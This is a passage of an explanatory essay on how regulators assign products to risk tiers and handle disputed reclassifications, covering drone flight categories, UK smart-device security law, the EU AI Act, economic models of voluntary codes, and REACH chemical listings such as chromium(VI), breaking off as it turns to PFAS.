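# How mixed voluntary and mandatory regimes have handled products whose risk class was disputed or changed

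## Risk tiers, voluntary codes and products that change tier

Most governments sort products by how much harm they could do into risk classes, or tiers, that decide which duties apply. They leave the safer products to light duties or the maker's own judgment, and keep permits, inspections and bans for the rest. This lets officials spend their time where they expect the most trouble, but it works only if products are in the right tier, and some turn out not to be. The classification of chemicals, medical devices and goods with both civilian and military uses has been disputed and revised for decades. AI systems, which the European Union and the larger developers now also sort by risk, have only a few years of such history.

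### One drone, three tiers

A consumer camera drone can move between tiers without any change to the drone itself. The EU has three categories of drone flight, "open", "specific" and "certified", which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in *Drones (UAS)*.

The owner of an 800-gram drone must register with the national aviation authority and pass an online test, and can then fly in the open category without asking permission. The owner must keep the drone in sight, stay below 120 metres, avoid crowds and drop nothing.

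If the owner takes a job inspecting several kilometres of pipeline, the drone has to go out of sight, which puts the flight in the specific category. The owner has to assess the risks, send the authority a plan for reducing them and wait for an authorisation, although a declaration is enough for certain standard flights. If the owner wants to carry something that could badly hurt people below, the flight may fall in the certified category, where the drone itself needs a certificate of airworthiness. In the British version of the rules, *Categories of UAS operations*, the operator needs a certificate too, and in some cases the pilot needs a licence. Certification is mostly for bigger drones, such as those that carry passengers, but the category doesn't depend only on size. The EU considers the drone's weight and specifications and what the operator means to do with it, and makes no distinction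 between flying for fun and flying for money.

Even the open category rests on enforceable rules. In plenty of other regimes the lightest tier contains little but advice.

### How voluntary codes and binding law combine

A voluntary code, which lawyers also call soft law, is a standard, pledge or guideline that no court enforces directly. Binding law, or hard law, is backed by penalties or by the power to keep a product off the market. Governments combine the two in at least three ways.

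Governments can publish a code first and legislate later. Britain did this for smart devices such as internet-connected doorbells, speakers and baby monitors. Its 2018 code of practice had 13 guidelines, and a European standard with 13 matching requirements followed in 2020. Parliament passed a law in 2022, and manufacturers have had to meet baseline requirements since 29 April 2024. The UK government's *Secure by design* says these requirements derive from the code and the standard. Only three matters became law at that point: passwords, a contact for people who find security flaws, and a statement of how long updates will continue. Manufacturers that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

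Many manufacturers had still not done these things when the law was about to take effect. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in the preceding months, found that 17 of 33 manufacturers had dealt with passwords on all their products and 9 of 33 had published update periods for all of them. The true proportions were probably lower, because the researchers had identified 394 manufacturers and some of those that declined to take part feared revealing that they did not comply. Those that answered were also preparing for a legal deadline, so even this limited compliance cannot be attributed to the code alone.

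A voluntary code can also fill in the detail of an existing law. The EU's 2024 AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and some other AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, but it leaves the technical method largely open. In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code with practical steps for labelling, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reported. A firm that ignores the code still has the labelling duty, so the word "voluntary" can mislead. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief on similar codes under the EU's law on online platforms, concludes that such instruments can have legal consequences in practice while remaining formally optional.

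A code can also cover products that fall below the legal threshold. Under Article 95 of the European Union's AI Act, officials encourage providers of AI systems outside the high-risk tier to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements voluntarily. Nobody can fine a provider for declining. If the system later becomes high-risk, a provider that followed the code might have less to change.

### Hazard and risk

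Regulators distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is the likelihood that it will, given how people come into contact with it and use it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk* gives the example of a shark in the sea, which is a hazard, while swimming with it is a risk. For chemicals, the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* bases hazard on a substance's intrinsic properties, while risk also takes account of exposure and probability. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels are a hazard because they release hydrogen cyanide when chewed, but Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) expects no ill effects in people who follow the consumption instructions.

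The distinction between hazard and risk affects what can move a product to another tier. If officials sort by hazard, a product should move only when they learn something new about its properties. If they sort by risk, greater exposure alone is enough. Many regimes combine the two, including REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation. Stockholm University's *Risk before hazard* attributes many complicated discussions among academics and politicians to REACH's use of both.

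### The tiers of the three main regimes

Under REACH, once the EU puts a substance on the Candidate List of substances of very high concern, suppliers must provide information about it. The EU may then add it to the Authorisation List, after which companies may not use it beyond a set date unless they have permission or the use is exempt. The EU can separately restrict a substance, which bans or limits specified uses for everyone.

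The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices in Class I, II or III, with the riskiest in Class III. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which is usually based on clinical evidence. Most Class II devices go through the lighter 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

American export controls have two lists. The State Department runs the stricter Munitions List, and exporters need a licence for nearly everything on it. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which mainly covers dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, munitions licensing depends on the nature of the article, whereas Commerce may also consider who will use an item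 and for what.

### Why a product changes tier

A reclassification is an official move from one tier to another. It is an up-classification if the new tier is stricter and a down-classification if the new tier is lighter. A legacy product is one that was already on sale when its tier or the rules changed.

New evidence is the most familiar cause. Tanning lamps used to sit in Class I, and manufacturers did not have to notify the FDA before selling them. On the strength of new information, FDA (2014) moved them to Class II, with special controls and a duty to notify. They were the same lamps. Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of many plastics, has a longer history. EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006, cut it about tenfold in 2015 after some 800 further studies, and in 2023 cut it again by a factor of 20,000. That account comes from ChemSec's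 *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026). ChemSec is a campaign group, and it tells the story to argue that early concerns about toxicity and widespread use should have been enough for a ban decades ago. One need not accept the argument to see that the official view of BPA changed enormously while the molecule did not. (An intake limit is not itself a tier, but it is the sort of finding that puts pressure on one.)

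A new use can do the same, as it did for the drone over the pipeline. The United States can still refuse an export licence for an ordinary commercial item on neither of its lists if the buyer is a foreign military or an organisation known to work on weapons proliferation.

A product's risk may also change because more people use it. A weak password on one smart doorbell is mostly its owner's problem, but millions of such doorbells are a resource for attackers. DSIT's researchers gave the growing number of connected devices, and of attacks on them, as the background to the British law, citing a finding by the security firm Kaspersky that attacks on these devices doubled between 2020 and 2021.

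Officials sometimes change a product's risk tier by changing the rules. New drones in the EU now carry class labels, and the rules for older, unlabelled drones became stricter after a transitional period. During that period, an unlabelled drone of 1.5 kilograms could fly as close as 50 metres to people if the pilot had the right training. Since 1 January 2024 it has had to stay 150 metres from built-up areas, under the same conditions as a drone of 20 kilograms. (EASA had originally given January 2023 as the end of the transition.) Rule changes can also lower a product's tier. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, EU legislators specified that AI used only for convenience, service efficiency and similar purposes is not a "safety component" of a product, a status that can put a system in the high-risk tier. This is a down-classification for any system that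 the older wording covered.

Products can also change tier because someone modifies them after sale. EASA does not allow autonomous drones, which fly safely without a pilot's intervention, in the open category, its lightest tier, because that category's simple verification system cannot check them adequately. A software update that made an ordinary drone autonomous would therefore take it out of the open category. EASA tells buyers of second-hand drones to make sure that nobody has modified them in a way that affects compliance. Under the AI Act, anyone who turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one becomes the legally responsible provider. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to change the system in this way.

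### Four kinds of dispute

People who disagree about a product's risk tier may be disagreeing about different things, and it helps to know which, because what settles one dispute won't help settle another.

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether BPA harms a foetus at low doses. Toxicologists can eventually answer this with more studies.

The dispute over whether a small drone is a toy is about definition, so no study can settle it. Money and effort depend on the answer, because the owner of a 249-gram camera drone must register unless the drone is a toy. Under EU law, a toy is a product designed or intended for play by children under 14. Market surveillance authorities judge doubtful cases, but a manufacturer can keep its drone out of the toy rules by printing a minimum age above 13 on the box. Similarly, smart-device makers in Britain told DSIT's researchers that they were unsure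 whether the law covered certain Bluetooth products, or goods sold to businesses but used by consumers.

The State and Commerce Departments have argued for years over which of them controls exports of particular items. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cited these disagreements among its reasons for calling the protection of critical technologies a high-risk area of government. An exporter in doubt can ask for a ruling, but the State Department, itself a party to the disagreements, processes the request.

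The remaining dispute is over how to treat a product, often already on sale, while the facts, the definition and the decision-maker are being settled. One answer is an interim tier, which imposes limited duties until the final tier is decided. Interim tiers can last for decades. When Congress created the modern device rules in 1976, some older device types went into Class III but stayed on the lighter 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or called for premarket approval. According to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, the agency launched an initiative in 2009 to finish making those decisions.

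Legislators have taken different approaches to existing products. Britain's smart-device law applies to any product made available to buyers, including stock already in the supply chain, and manufacturers warned that they might have to scrap goods they could not fix. Under the EU's AI law, the main duties begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, and do not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

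### Kinds of evidence, and why there is so little of it

Five kinds of evidence bear on how well regimes handle disputed or changed risk classes. Theory can suggest which effects to expect and under what conditions, but not how large they are. Official records usually give only the dates and numbers of reclassifications. Estimating how a reclassification affected prices, innovation or injuries requires a statistical comparison with products that were not reclassified. Evaluations of voluntary programmes compare members' behaviour with that of outsiders, but any difference could arise because the better firms were the ones that joined. Case histories show the order of events and people's motives well, but the cases historians choose are rarely typical.

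Reclassifications are few, at least where anyone has counted them. The FDA has had to publish the number and type of devices it reclassifies each year only since a 2012 law. Regulators also don't assign products to tiers at random. The FDA moved tanning lamps because it had reason to worry about them, so a simple comparison with the Class I devices it left alone would mix the effect of the new tier with differences that already existed.

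The worst gap is in data on harm. A chemical that is harmful at low doses may do its damage over years, and almost everyone may be exposed to it. A firm that suspects it is breaking the rules has little reason to talk to a surveyor. For export controls, the harm would be a weapon built abroad with American parts, which the builder is unlikely to report. The Government Accountability Office complained in 2007 that the United States had no systematic way of telling whether its export controls worked.

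## What theory predicts about voluntary codes and disputed risk classes

Because there have been so few reclassifications, much of the thinking about them rests on models. Economists built several of the main models to explain pollution agreements, in which a firm cuts its emissions voluntarily and the alternative is a law. These models apply fairly well to products if a stricter tier takes the place of the law, though a pollution law usually covers a whole industry and a reclassification may affect a single product.

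### Codes under threat of law

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement, and if the firm refuses, legislators may or may not impose a mandate. The firm compares the cost of the code, which is certain, with the cost of the mandate, which is not. It accepts if

cost of the code ≤ probability of a mandate × cost of the mandate.

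If a mandate would cost a firm €10 million and the firm puts the chance of one at 30%, it will spend up to €3 million on a voluntary code that would prevent it. If the chance drops to 10%, it will spend at most €1 million, and if legislators lose interest altogether, it will spend nothing.

A regulator has reasons to settle for the €3 million. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, note that the agreement's benefits are certain and that it saves the work of getting a law passed. The first precautions also tend to be cheap. If costs rise with the square of the protection, €3 million buys about 55% of the protection that the full €10 million would buy, whereas holding out for the law yields 30% on average. In an earlier version of their paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with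 a single firm there is always some agreement that suits both sides, and that effort generally increases as a law becomes more likely.

In a dispute over a product's tier, the probability in the formula is the chance that the product will be moved to a stricter tier, which stays above zero while the dispute is open. Once officials make a final decision for the lighter tier, makers lose their main reason to follow the code, though they may have others that the formula leaves out, such as customers or investors who reward good behaviour. How fast the code then weakens should depend on what makers spent money on, because they can cancel a yearly inspection at once but a redesign is already built into the product.

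When one regulatory threat covers a whole industry, a voluntary code can meet its target even if some firms don't take part. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) give an example of two identical firms that emit 10 units each. The regulator wants a total of 16 and will otherwise impose a tax that leaves each firm with $64 in profit. If both firms cut to 8, each makes $96. If one firm stays at 10 and the other cuts to 6, they still meet the target, and the first makes $100 while the second makes $84. The second firm keeps cutting because it would make only $64 under the tax. The total cost is twice what it would be if both firms cut equally, because each further cut costs a firm more. If the regulator wants a total of 12 instead, a lone participant does no better than under the tax, and the code may never start.

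### Codes that forestall a law

Firms also act before any official has offered them a deal. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that people who want a law must spend time and money organising. Firms can improve just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found that a likelier law can produce either more voluntary effort or less. The table applies their formulas to a case in which a campaign costs the campaigners a tenth of what they would gain from the law. The second column gives the voluntary standard that would deter them from campaigning, as a share of the law's standard. The next two columns are shares of the law's cost to the industry.

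| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary standard needed | Cost of meeting it | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 15% | Act |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 50% | Wait |
| 80% | 88% | 77% | 80% | Act |

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, when a law is unlikely, a modest voluntary effort is enough to deter campaigners. When a law is nearly certain, the industry saves a little by acting before it passes. In between, deterring campaigners costs more than risking the law, so the industry does nothing. If the probability of a law fell from 50% to 15%, the industry would therefore do more, whereas the firm in Segerson and Miceli's model would do less. The predictions differ because Segerson and Miceli's firm bargains with a regulator, who can accept whatever effort the threat will support. Lyon and Maxwell's model has no bargaining, and voluntary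 effort is wasted unless it stops the campaign.

Fleckinger and Glachant model self-regulation and negotiated agreements together. In their model, a firm first improves on its own, then negotiates with the regulator, who can turn to legislators if the talks fail. Early improvements reduce what a law would add, so the regulator puts less effort into getting a law passed, and the firm faces a weaker threat. They conclude that early self-regulation leaves society worse off if the regulator then settles for an agreement, and better off if a law is the only other option. This depends on the order of moves, and they note that a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which legislators act before the negotiation, gives the opposite answer.

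A maker that adopts half of the strict tier's precautions while officials decide its product's disputed risk class makes the product safer and weakens the case for moving it to that tier. Officials then judge the product on a safety record from a period when its maker was being unusually careful.

### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend that officials use tit-for-tat with firms that may or may not cooperate. The official begins with persuasion, gets tougher if the firm breaks the rules, and eases off when it complies. They picture the available sanctions as a pyramid, whose layers Baldwin and Black (2008) describe in *Really responsive regulation*. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss.

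A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government offers self-regulation first. If that fails, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", under which firms write their own rules and officials ratify them, then enforce them where the firms don't. The next step is ordinary command regulation, first with discretion over punishment and then without it. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the tougher the top of the pyramid, the less often officials will have to use it.

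A voluntary code backed by binding law looks a lot like the second pyramid, but risk tiers don't fit it well. Officials move up the pyramid in response to a maker's conduct, but they are supposed to pick a tier by how dangerous the product is. A maker can cooperate fully and still have a harmful product. If officials move a whole product type to a higher tier because one maker misbehaved, they also punish its honest competitors.

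Baldwin and Black identify other difficulties. Where the risk is catastrophic, officials may have to start near the top of the enforcement pyramid. Moving back down is hard because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion depends on. Some firms follow their competitors or the habits of their trade and barely notice the regulator. Officials also have to detect the conduct they are supposed to respond to. In English sea fishing, they report, inspectors could check only a very small share of vessels and landings, and the quota system relied heavily on self-reporting.

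### Two ways to get a tier wrong

None of this tells an official where to put a product whose danger is in doubt. Some simple decision theory helps. The official can make two errors: putting a harmful product in the light tier, which costs H, or putting a safe one in the strict tier, which costs B, mostly in lost benefits and needless paperwork. If the probability that the product is harmful is p, the light tier has an expected cost of p × H and the strict tier has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. The strict tier is the better choice when

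p > B / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 9, the cut-off is a 10% chance of harm. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is 1.8 under the light tier and 0.8 under the strict tier, so the strict tier is better. At 5%, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so the light tier is better.

The formula separates disagreement about the chance of harm from disagreement about how H compares with B, which people often confuse. Two toxicologists may agree that the chance of harm is 15% and still want different tiers, because one thinks H is nine times B, which puts the cut-off at 10%, and the other thinks it's four times B, which puts it at 20%. More studies of the product would not necessarily resolve their disagreement. The formula is also crude, because it assumes that the strict tier prevents all the harm and that someone can put H and B on the same scale, which is hard when one is illness and the other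 is delayed sales.

So far the model has assumed that officials choose once. In practice they can correct mistakes, so the cut-off also depends on how long each kind of mistake lasts. Let H and B be costs per year. If officials take four years to move a harmful product up and one year to move a safe one down, the two errors cost 36 and 1, and the cut-off falls from 10% to under 3%. If instead they can pull a harmful product within a year but need ten years to release a safe one, the errors cost 9 and 10, and the cut-off rises to about 53%. An official who knows that the strict tier is hard to leave should therefore want much better evidence before putting a product in it. Soft contact lenses waited nearly a decade for the down-classification that the FDA made in 1994, according to Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of American device reclassifications.

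Irreversible errors are the extreme case. If a harmful product does permanent damage, H includes everything that follows, and the cut-off drops towards zero. Likewise, B includes everything that follows if a wrongly strict tier permanently removes a useful product from the market.

Sometimes officials can learn about a product only by letting people use it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study such activities when they are costly to reverse, and analyze when a regulator should commit to not reviewing them again. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a less risky way to learn. The regulator either releases the product immediately or first tests it in a "sandbox", a controlled setting, and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A sandbox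 is in effect an interim tier, but one meant to produce the evidence for choosing the final tier.

### Approval before sale or liability after it

A regulator can require a firm to prove that its product is safe before selling it, or allow the sale and leave injured customers to sue. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) summarises a 2011 model by Immordino and colleagues that supports something like a tier system. In this model, low-risk products do best with no regulation, dangerous ones need rising fines, and approval before sale makes sense when harm is likely and the law limits how large a fine can be.

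Rogers draws on two further models of approval. In the first (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), approval is irreversible. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; final version 2022) adds learning after sale and the option to withdraw the product. Everyone starts with some degree of belief that the product is good, and evidence raises or lowers it. An ideal planner tests the product while the belief is middling, abandons the product if the belief falls low enough, and approves it if the belief rises high enough. After approval, the planner withdraws the product only if the belief falls to a third level, which is never above the approval level and is normally below it.

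So a product can reasonably stay on sale with evidence that would not have got it approved. With the figures above, the planner would leave it on sale at a probability of harm somewhat over 10%, because a product in use keeps producing evidence and withdrawal in this model is final. This gives some support to lighter treatment of legacy products, but less if nobody is collecting the evidence.

Unlike the planner, a firm left alone would sell its product at once and never withdraw it, since Henry and colleagues assume that it earns the same whether or not the product is harmful. That assumption is reasonable where buyers can't detect the harm, but less so where they can. Liability corrects the firm's behavior, but it can overshoot when much of a product's benefit goes to people other than the firm, as with a vaccine. The firm then pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit,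 so it gives up too soon. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend lenient approval and no liability for such products. Where the firm captures most of the benefit, they would keep liability and set approval and withdrawal standards at the planner's levels.

Rogers applies this trade-off to a change of risk class. When the FDA moves a device type to a lower class, it can change the wait before sale, the required level of safety and the maker's exposure to lawsuits all at once. Makers in Classes II and III have often been able to cite their compliance with FDA rules as a defence in court. Class I makers have no such defence, so a move from Class II to Class I may give a maker more reason to prevent injuries. That incentive is weaker for a small firm, which would go bankrupt before paying the full damages, and for a young technology, because makers can't easily guard against failures that nobody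 has seen yet. Rogers's data broadly fit this account.

### What the models take for granted

Fleckinger and Glachant assume that the regulator wants whatever is best for society. They admit that, taken literally, their reasoning would favour abolishing the legislature and giving all power to the regulator. Real officials deal with the same few firms for years and may come to see things their way, a problem known as regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the cooperation they rely on also makes capture more likely. Their remedy is "tripartism", which includes citizen groups in dealings between officials and firms. This seems more promising for nursing homes, which Braithwaite studied, than for military electronics, where outsiders may not be allowed to know what is in dispute.

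Firms also usually know more about their products than officials do, or could find out more cheaply. Figueroa and colleagues model when a firm would investigate. Regulators in the model can act only after a product is on sale, and they can't fine a firm without proof of harm. If the expected harm is modest, regulators allow products about which little is known, so a firm that investigates gains nothing and risks a fine. If the expected harm is large, regulators ban such products, but a firm that proves how harmful its product is faces fines that take all its profit. In both cases the firm doesn't investigate. Rules that would lead it to investigate have to be worse in some other respect, for example by allowing bans without proof even where the expected harm is small. For risk tiers, this means that the placement of products with unknown risks matters a good deal, because a maker whose untested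 product is in the light tier has little to gain from testing it.

Regulators often can't carry out a threat to legislate, because legislators have to pass the law and firms lobby them. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may offer voluntary programmes where opposition has made a binding tax impossible. In that case, a code is a sign that there is no threat behind it. This is a serious problem for the threat model, but the code may still be useful. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considers agreements that nobody can enforce, made under the threat of a law from a legislature that the polluter lobbies. These agreements never reach the best outcome for society, but they sometimes do better than a law would, because the polluter would have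 lobbied to weaken the law too.

### Predictions to test

- If the threat model is right, makers will cut back on a voluntary code after officials rule out up-classification, starting with recurring costs such as inspections. If makers are mainly forestalling campaigners, effort may rise as the threat recedes.
- Industry-wide codes will leave some firms outside, and the stricter the target, the more likely the code is to fail altogether.
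- Officials who find it slow to move products down will ask for stronger evidence before moving them up.
- Makers will investigate hazards more where untested products start in the strict tier and can earn their way out.
- When a down-classification exposes makers to more lawsuits, safety will improve most at large firms and in mature product types.

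## Official records: chemicals under the EU's REACH regulation

A new industrial chemical enters REACH in the lightest tier. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its properties, but doesn't need an official to agree that it is safe. Officials later look for dangerous chemicals among the more than 20,000 registered substances. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, makers have little reason to investigate such a product, and in practice missing data have been a major obstacle to moving substances into stricter tiers.

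### The steps from registration to authorisation

REACH requires more data at higher tonnages. Below ten tonnes a year, nobody systematically checks whether a substance is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning it lasts in the environment, builds up in living things and poisons them.

ECHA and the national authorities screen the registrations. They may ask for more tests, conclude that a substance needs no further action, or prepare a case for a stricter tier. A company's duty at this point is to supply data. It usually gets advance warning of a proposal, because a public register lists the substances that authorities intend to propose, and it can choose to use that time to look for a substitute.

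A substance can qualify as one "of very high concern" if it causes cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm; if it is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic; or if it raises an equivalent level of concern. ECHA used the last, open-ended ground in February 2026 to list n-hexane, an ingredient of some cleaning agents. ChemRadar's *11 substances were added to the EU REACH Candidate List* (2026) describes this as the first such listing for damage to the nervous system. The EU often decides whether a substance causes cancer earlier, under its separate law on classification and labelling, and the long dispute over titanium dioxide took place under that law.

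After an authority makes its case for listing a substance, ECHA opens a 45-day public consultation. If the comments raise objections, a committee of delegates from the member states must agree unanimously before ECHA can list the substance. If they can't, the Commission decides. For DBDPE, a flame retardant, the consultation opened on 27 June 2025 and ECHA listed the substance on 5 November, according to QIMA (2025), a product-testing company. This took a little over four months, not counting the time spent preparing the case.

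Suppliers have information duties for any article that contains more than 0.1% of a substance on the Candidate List, and must also notify ECHA if the total exceeds one tonne a year, according to Bureau Veritas' *New SVHC under REACH*. Consumers who ask whether a product contains the substance are entitled to an answer within 45 days. Companies can otherwise go on selling and using it as before, so any that use less of it at this stage do so by choice or because their customers object.

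ECHA then recommends some of the listed substances for the Authorisation List, giving priority to those that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, used in large volumes, or spread widely through use. The Commission decides with the member states which to add. It sets a sunset date for each substance, when the ban on unauthorised use begins, and a latest application date at least 18 months earlier. A company that applies in time may keep using the substance past the sunset date until the Commission decides on its application. This interim tier can last for years.

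The applicant must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. It also writes the analysis of alternatives, although it has an interest in finding none. ECHA invites outsiders to suggest alternatives, but these consultations have often produced little. Two ECHA committees, one for risk and one for socio-economic analysis, give opinions, and the Commission then decides. Each permit covers a particular use and has a review date, often earlier than the company requested. Until then, the holder must keep looking for a substitute.

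Restriction is a parallel route that doesn't require a substance to be on the Candidate List. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, proposes a restriction on the ground that certain uses pose an unacceptable risk, and the same two committees give opinions. Officials can restrict a substance even if nothing can replace it. The main difference between the routes is that authorisation requires a company to justify continuing to use the substance, whereas restriction requires officials to justify stopping its use.

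### Counts and waiting times

| What the records count | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Registered substances | over 23,500, of which 15,544 had full and active registrations | December 2022 |
| Candidate List | 253 entries | February 2026 |
| Authorisation List | 59 entries | December 2022 |
| Substances and groups under restriction | 71 | December 2022 |
| Applications for authorisation | 283, for 471 uses | December 2022 |

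The figure for the Candidate List comes from Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). It is far below what officials once expected. In 2013 ECHA thought there would be about 1,500 substances of very high concern. By February 2020 the list held 303, of which 86 were also on the Authorisation List. (That count apparently treats the members of a group as separate substances, since ECHA's own total at the end of the year was 211 substances and groups.)

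In 2013 EU governments set out to identify all "relevant" and "currently known" substances of very high concern by the end of 2020, and ECHA reported meeting that target with 211 entries on the list. Both qualifications matter, because nobody can know that a substance is of very high concern if the basic tests are missing. Since then the list has grown by about eight entries a year, roughly half its earlier pace.

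Figures available in 2023 show that ECHA's wider screening had sorted 22,371 registered substances by the state of the official work on them. For 2,446 of them, or 11%, officials were already taking action or proposed none. For the other 89%, they were still assessing the need for rules, waiting for data or considering what to do. Those substances are not necessarily dangerous, but their place in the lightest tier was a starting position that no official had yet confirmed. ECHA aims to have "full clarity" by 2027.

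Moving a substance from the Candidate List to the Authorisation List can take years. Trichloroethylene, a solvent for degreasing metal, took about three years, and chromium trioxide took 28 months. But about three quarters of the substances placed on the Candidate List by the end of 2022 had not reached the Authorisation List, so a typical time calculated only from those that had would understate how long the process takes. Some of the rest are not awaiting that step, because officials may prefer a restriction or see no need for more than disclosure.

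Applications also wait at the last step, the Commission's decision. By December 2021 the Commission had decided 145 of the 246 applications it had received, and the other applicants were in the interim tier. By the end of 2022, no company had applied for permission to use 29 of the 59 substances on the Authorisation List. These cases can't be assumed to be successes, because the records don't show whether companies found a substitute, moved the work outside the EU or had already stopped using the substance. To tell whether listing itself reduced use, researchers would need to compare these substances with ones that officials did not list.

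### Hexavalent chromium

Hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI), is a form of the metal that can cause lung cancer in workers who inhale it. Its compounds also protect metal very well from corrosion, and aircraft makers, car makers and many plating firms depend on them. It is the main example of a substance that the EU put in its strict tier and then decided to regulate under another instrument.

ECHA added chromium trioxide, the most widely used of these compounds, to the Candidate List in December 2010. It went on the Authorisation List in April 2013, with a latest application date in March 2016 and a sunset date in September 2017. Companies had nearly seven years' notice, which many used to prepare applications. By the end of 2022, chromium trioxide accounted for more than 70 of the 283 applications under REACH and 192 of the 471 uses.

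One of the applications came from a group of suppliers on behalf of their customers. The Commission granted most of it in December 2020, more than three years after the sunset date, and the customers lawfully kept using the substance in the meantime. The European Parliament challenged the decision in court, and in April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of the authorisation because the Commission had not adequately assessed the effects of continued use on health and the environment. Only one earlier authorisation had been annulled. It covered lead chromate pigments, which also contain chromium(VI), and the court found that the Commission had overlooked suitable alternatives.

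In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead. According to Freyr Solutions' *European Commission (EC) advanced restriction of chromium(VI) substances under REACH regulation*, the Commission said that an unexpectedly high number of applications had overwhelmed ECHA's committees, and that the delays were undermining the protection of health and the environment. The court ruling probably added to the pressure, since customers who could no longer rely on their suppliers' permit had a reason to apply for their own. But most of the applications came before the ruling, so it can't be the whole explanation.

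The Authorisation List seems to have been designed for substances that a few companies would ask to keep using. A plating shop applying for its own permit must write a risk assessment and an analysis of alternatives, which two committees must review, even if another shop has just done the same for the same kind of acid bath. A restriction replaces these separate applications with one set of conditions for everyone.

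ECHA's proposed restriction on chromium(VI) substances would set limit values and give companies 18 months to meet them, according to TSG Consulting's *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium (VI) substances*. The Commission had asked ECHA to widen the scope in May 2024. Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) advances REACH restriction proposal for certain chromium(VI) substances* notes that the proposal also covers barium chromate, which was not on the Authorisation List, because companies might otherwise have switched to it.

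It is hard to say whether this is an up-classification or a down-classification. The new regime looks lighter for companies that meet the limits, since they would no longer need a permit or have to prove that nothing else works. Companies that can't meet them would lose the chance to argue that their use is worth the risk, unless the final text contains an exemption. Workers might well be safer under a limit that applies everywhere than under a strict permit system that runs years behind, but this depends on how strict the final limits are and whether inspectors check them.

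The EU plans to take chromium (VI) substances off the Authorisation List and restrict them in one coordinated step, which avoids a gap in the rules. EcoMundo's *European Commission Outlines Transition Towards Restriction of Chromium (VI) Substances under REACH* explains that existing authorisations will not automatically carry over, and that any transitional arrangements may differ from the terms companies were granted. This gives authorisation holders a grievance, since they may have spent heavily on authorisations with years left to run.

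Meanwhile, officials are in effect still issuing permits under the authorisation regime that they have decided to abandon. At their March 2026 meetings, ECHA's committees worked on the restriction and also agreed 11 draft opinions on applications for authorisation, all about chromium(VI), according to CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026). The following month the European Commission (2026) partly granted a French plating company's application to use chromium trioxide.

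The socio-economic committee agreed a draft opinion on restricting 13 chromium(VI) compounds, and a consultation on it ran from 17 June to 17 August 2026. As of the end of July, the final opinion was expected at a later committee meeting, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium*. The Commission must then draft the restriction and put it to the member states. Sixteen years after chromium trioxide went on the Candidate List, the companies that use it still don't know on what terms they will be able to continue.

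### PFAS and the attempt to decide for a whole group

Chromium(VI) involved about a dozen compounds. PFAS number about 10,000, of which more than 1,400 are in production and use, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). They are used in non-stick pans, rainwear, firefighting foam and semiconductor manufacturing, and are called "forever chemicals" because their stable carbon-fluorine bonds make them break down extremely slowly. Studies have linked some of them to cancer and reduced fertility, but nobody has tested most PFAS thoroughly.

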